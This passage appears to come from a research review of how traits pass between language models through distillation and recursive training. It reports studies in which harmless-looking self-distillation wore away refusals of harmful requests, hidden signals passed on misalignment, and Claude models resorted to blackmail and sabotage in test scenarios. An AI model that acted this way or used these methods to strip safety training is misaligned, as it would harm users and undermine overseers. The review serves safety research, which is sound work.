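Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this more thoroughly, using several versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical increase in those cases.

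| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

For models that shared neither, chance would rarely put more than about 2% of students above every control. A shared base is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to need long training that damaged the student's language.

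Part of the hidden signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in those frequencies. Students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo, another open model.

Subliminal learning is clearly fragile, but Nief and colleagues go too far in calling it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia with all the weights trained.

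Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose how the preference passes from teacher to student in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing this change in the student removed over half of its new preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly did not make the model favor the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences. If this account is right, a student can inherit only preferences that its base model already represents strongly, so its own prior limits what the teacher can pass on.

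### Topics, attitudes and harmful advice

A student can also pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude toward it. In 53 of 56 cases in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers began to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's favorite thing. For owls and the color crimson, the shift was about as large when the teacher hated the thing as when it loved it. The students' answers did reflect the teacher's attitude, though, and they named crimson as their favorite color 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. The copy can also be inexact in another way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to name something related to the teacher's favorite.

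Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested something closer to values. They made teacher models harmful by fine-tuning each on one kind of bad response, such as dangerous medical advice. They then trained a student, starting from the same original model, on a teacher's responses to ordinary prompts, after another model had filtered out harmful responses. With Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 57.6% of the student's answers after this training were misaligned, meaning coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. When the training prompts were math problems, the student's rate was only 25.6%, despite about six times as many prompts.

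Filtering the teacher's text can't fully solve this problem, because a student can learn from a teacher without training on any text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only provides the probability it would have given each token. A student trained this way had a misalignment rate of 67.2%. With another model, Qwen3 14B, filtering out the student's own harmful responses during training did not change the final rate.

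To separate the teacher's influence from the text's, Askin and colleagues took token probabilities from one harmful model and responses from another. A teacher trained to give bad medical tutoring produced misalignment rates of 52.8% with its own responses and 51.7% with responses from a model trained to write bad sports summaries. With the sports model as the teacher, the rates were 16.4% and 12.8%. The teacher therefore mattered far more than which model wrote the text. But in ordinary distillation the student sees only the teacher's text, so a developer can't separate the two influences this way.

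### Do models return to their earlier habits?

Harmful teachers only partly changed their students' behavior. But when Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students returned almost completely to their original behavior. One possible reason is that the original models had undergone extensive safety training, so the students had an established behavior to return to. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers filtered the harmful teachers' responses but not the aligned teachers'.

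Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to something older, their behavior from pre-training. They call this tendency elasticity and compare a model's training datasets to springs connected in a row. Further fine-tuning disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset, and the size of the dataset *D* and the size of the disturbance Δ are related by

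|*D*| × Δ ≈ constant

If pre-training used 1,000 times as much text as safety training, a little further fine-tuning should disturb the safety behavior roughly 1,000 times as much as the behavior learned in pre-training.

One of their experiments resembles distillation. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, it was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, but some of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

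Ji and colleagues conclude that moving back is easier, but loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier copies wrote more uniform answers, any model could imitate them with a lower loss. Subtracting each copy's loss on its own answers would make the comparison fairer.

In another experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The lower end point is the better evidence for elasticity, because a higher starting point could explain the faster fall but not the lower end point. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were close to their pre-training behavior. But the unsafe conversations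 also pushed the models toward unsafe behavior directly, so neutral text would better test whether pre-training exerts a pull of its own.

The rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training, as the theory predicts. However, the theory treats a model as if it had learned all its datasets together. Developers train on them in sequence, so the most recent data may have more influence than its size suggests. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity over the whole course of training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory by arguing that some examples drive the reversion more than others, especially those that conflict most with what the aligned model would have written, in which case the content of the new data would matter as well as the amount.

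### Do traits grow when the loop repeats?

Values could also strengthen with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. They gave the first model in each chain a trait, then made each later model by training a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers.

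The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models learned from documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed clear growth, defined as at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the growth that Roe and colleagues tried to repeat was fragile. In one chat chain where optimism had grown, none of ten repeats with the same first model reproduced the growth. Larger training sets generally preserved a trait better, which fits the theory that fuller messages slow the drift toward a shared prior.

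Traits did grow reliably under a different procedure. Each model started from its predecessor's weights, and training rewarded it for preferring the predecessor's answers to the original model's. This pushed the model further from its starting point in every round. When Roe and colleagues went back to starting each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

Repeated fine-tuning doesn't have the same political effect with every model and dataset. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained models repeatedly on generated tweets, starting from tweets by either left-wing or right-wing senators. The output gradually became more politically neutral, and the size and direction of the shift depended on the lean of the original tweets. An attractor near the center could cause this, but so could the loss of partisan phrases, as in news summaries. By contrast, Roe and colleagues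 cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and others in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on political documents it had written.

### When people choose what to keep

People often choose which of a model's outputs to keep, and the next model may train only on those. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) showed that repeating this process in effect trains the model to satisfy the preferences behind those choices, even if nobody intends it to.

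For example, suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that users are 1.5 times as likely to keep a flattering answer as a frank one. If each new model reproduces the mix that users kept, the odds of flattery rise by half in each round. Flattering answers would make up 88% of the total after five rounds and 98% after ten. If the first model flattered users in 5% of its answers, the share would reach 75% after ten rounds and keep rising. Both chains converge on the answers users prefer rather than on the models' priors.

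*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) demonstrated this with an image generator and a set of small pictures in ten categories. As the generator trained repeatedly on the preferred pictures, it produced more and more airplanes, the most popular category. Adding real pictures to the training data moved the mix of categories back toward the original, but a small number was not enough when an attacker had manipulated the selection.

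The people who choose a model's outputs may not provide a fixed standard, because their preferences may change as they get used to those outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows mathematically that this changes where the loop can settle.

### Refusals that wore away

A model's behavior can also change without a harmful teacher or anyone preferring harmful answers. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a procedure in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher has extra context, such as an instruction or feedback, that the student lacks. Training teaches the student to behave as if it had that context, which is useful if the context is good advice.

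In one version, the teacher writes an answer *y* to a request *x* after seeing the extra context *f*. The loss is the average, over such answers, of

Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) )

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the token at position *t*, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, with zero meaning they are identical. Each update changes only the student's probabilities. In the recursive procedure, the updated student becomes the next teacher, with the same context added again.

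The extra context was a short, harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The 20 training requests were harmful ones that the original models had refused or answered safely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured compliance with 440 other unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters, after only four to six passes through the 20 requests. In a version where the student wrote the answers, compliance still reached about 50%. Scores in math and instruction following hardly changed, so a test of general abilities would not have revealed the problem.

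These figures come from the worst point in each chain, because the researchers chose the round with the highest misalignment on separate test questions and excluded models that had become incoherent. The rise is still far too large to be a result of that choice. Several controls help to narrow down the cause:

| Change to the procedure | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Add the cue to the prompt, without training | About the same or lower |
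| Keep the original model as the teacher throughout | No increase |
| Fine-tune on the original teacher's 20 safe answers | Slight decrease |
| Use the cue "Do not help with my request" | About the same or lower |
| Train on randomly generated harmless requests | No misalignment |

The last result comes from preliminary tests, for which the paper gives no figures. Harmless requests aren't a reliable protection, however. When the teacher wrote the answers, compliance still rose to 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4 with only 5 harmful requests among the 20. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found particular harmless requests that weakened refusals without any harmful ones in the training set.

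The fixed cue may seem artificial, so they also tried messages from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals. In one version, the user responded positively to each of the student's answers, and began by praising refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. This may be partly because the user praised whatever the model wrote, including unsafe answers once they appeared. Praise can't explain why compliance reached as much as 64% in the other version, where the user only stated a preference, such as for clear explanations, before the teacher answered.

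### A return to a prior, or an effect of the cue?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that the loop then amplifies the change. They found that the trained model differed from the original mostly in those first words, which other research has found are also the words that safety training changes most. Their explanation is only a hypothesis, but together with the controls it supports some inferences about whether the models were returning to a prior.

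Compliance rose only when the teacher changed along with the student, so something must have accumulated from round to round. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this. If any further fine-tuning returned a model to its pre-training behavior, compliance should also have risen after fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers or when the original model was used as a fixed teacher.

Yet the rise in compliance can't simply be the cue's effect added up over six passes. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, a 72-fold increase in the odds, so the cue would have had to double the odds on each pass. But adding the cue to the original model's prompt didn't raise compliance at all, and repeating an effect of zero or less can't produce an increase.

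A mixture of the two explanations seems more plausible. The cue may gradually make the usual opening of a refusal less likely, after which the model falls back on its prior in the broad sense, which includes a strong habit of answering questions. Two unrelated cues led to the same behavior, which is some evidence for this. But the habit could come from post-training rather than pre-training, since post-training also teaches models to be helpful.

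High compliance was also temporary. After enough rounds, the models produced degenerate text, sometimes just repeating the cue. The effect was larger in larger models, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations. Ji and colleagues found more rebound in larger models, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that larger models also respond more strongly to cues.

A better test would run the same cue on two models, one that refuses harmful requests and one that always complies. If both behaved alike afterwards, that would show convergence. Comparing them with the pre-trained base model would then show whether they were returning to its behavior.

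### Training text that carried values into new situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a similar technique to improve a model's values. They examined why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where the AI had to act for itself. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the models reverted to expectations learned in pre-training, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

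Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well in similar scenarios, but this lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for instance to think carefully about the AI's role and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choice more often, and after training on them the rate was about 3%. As in self-distillation, the student learned to behave this way without seeing the instruction that had shaped its training text. But they didn't use the updated model as the next teacher, and the instruction was about values.

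In the most efficient training text, an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act), the misalignment rate was 19%.

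Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations a model falls back on. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

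These results fit the idea that the models had been reverting to a pre-training prior, but the stories might instead have taught Claude a new habit without changing its predictions about how AIs in general behave. One could check by renaming the AI in the test. If the stories changed the model's predictions about AIs in general, its behavior should improve under the new name too.

Anthropic tested its own models, mostly with its own evaluations, and trained only one generation this way. In Roe and colleagues' chains, traits mostly persisted or faded when each model started from the same base. A second generation trained on the first one's answers would therefore probably keep the improved values at about the same strength or lose some of them.
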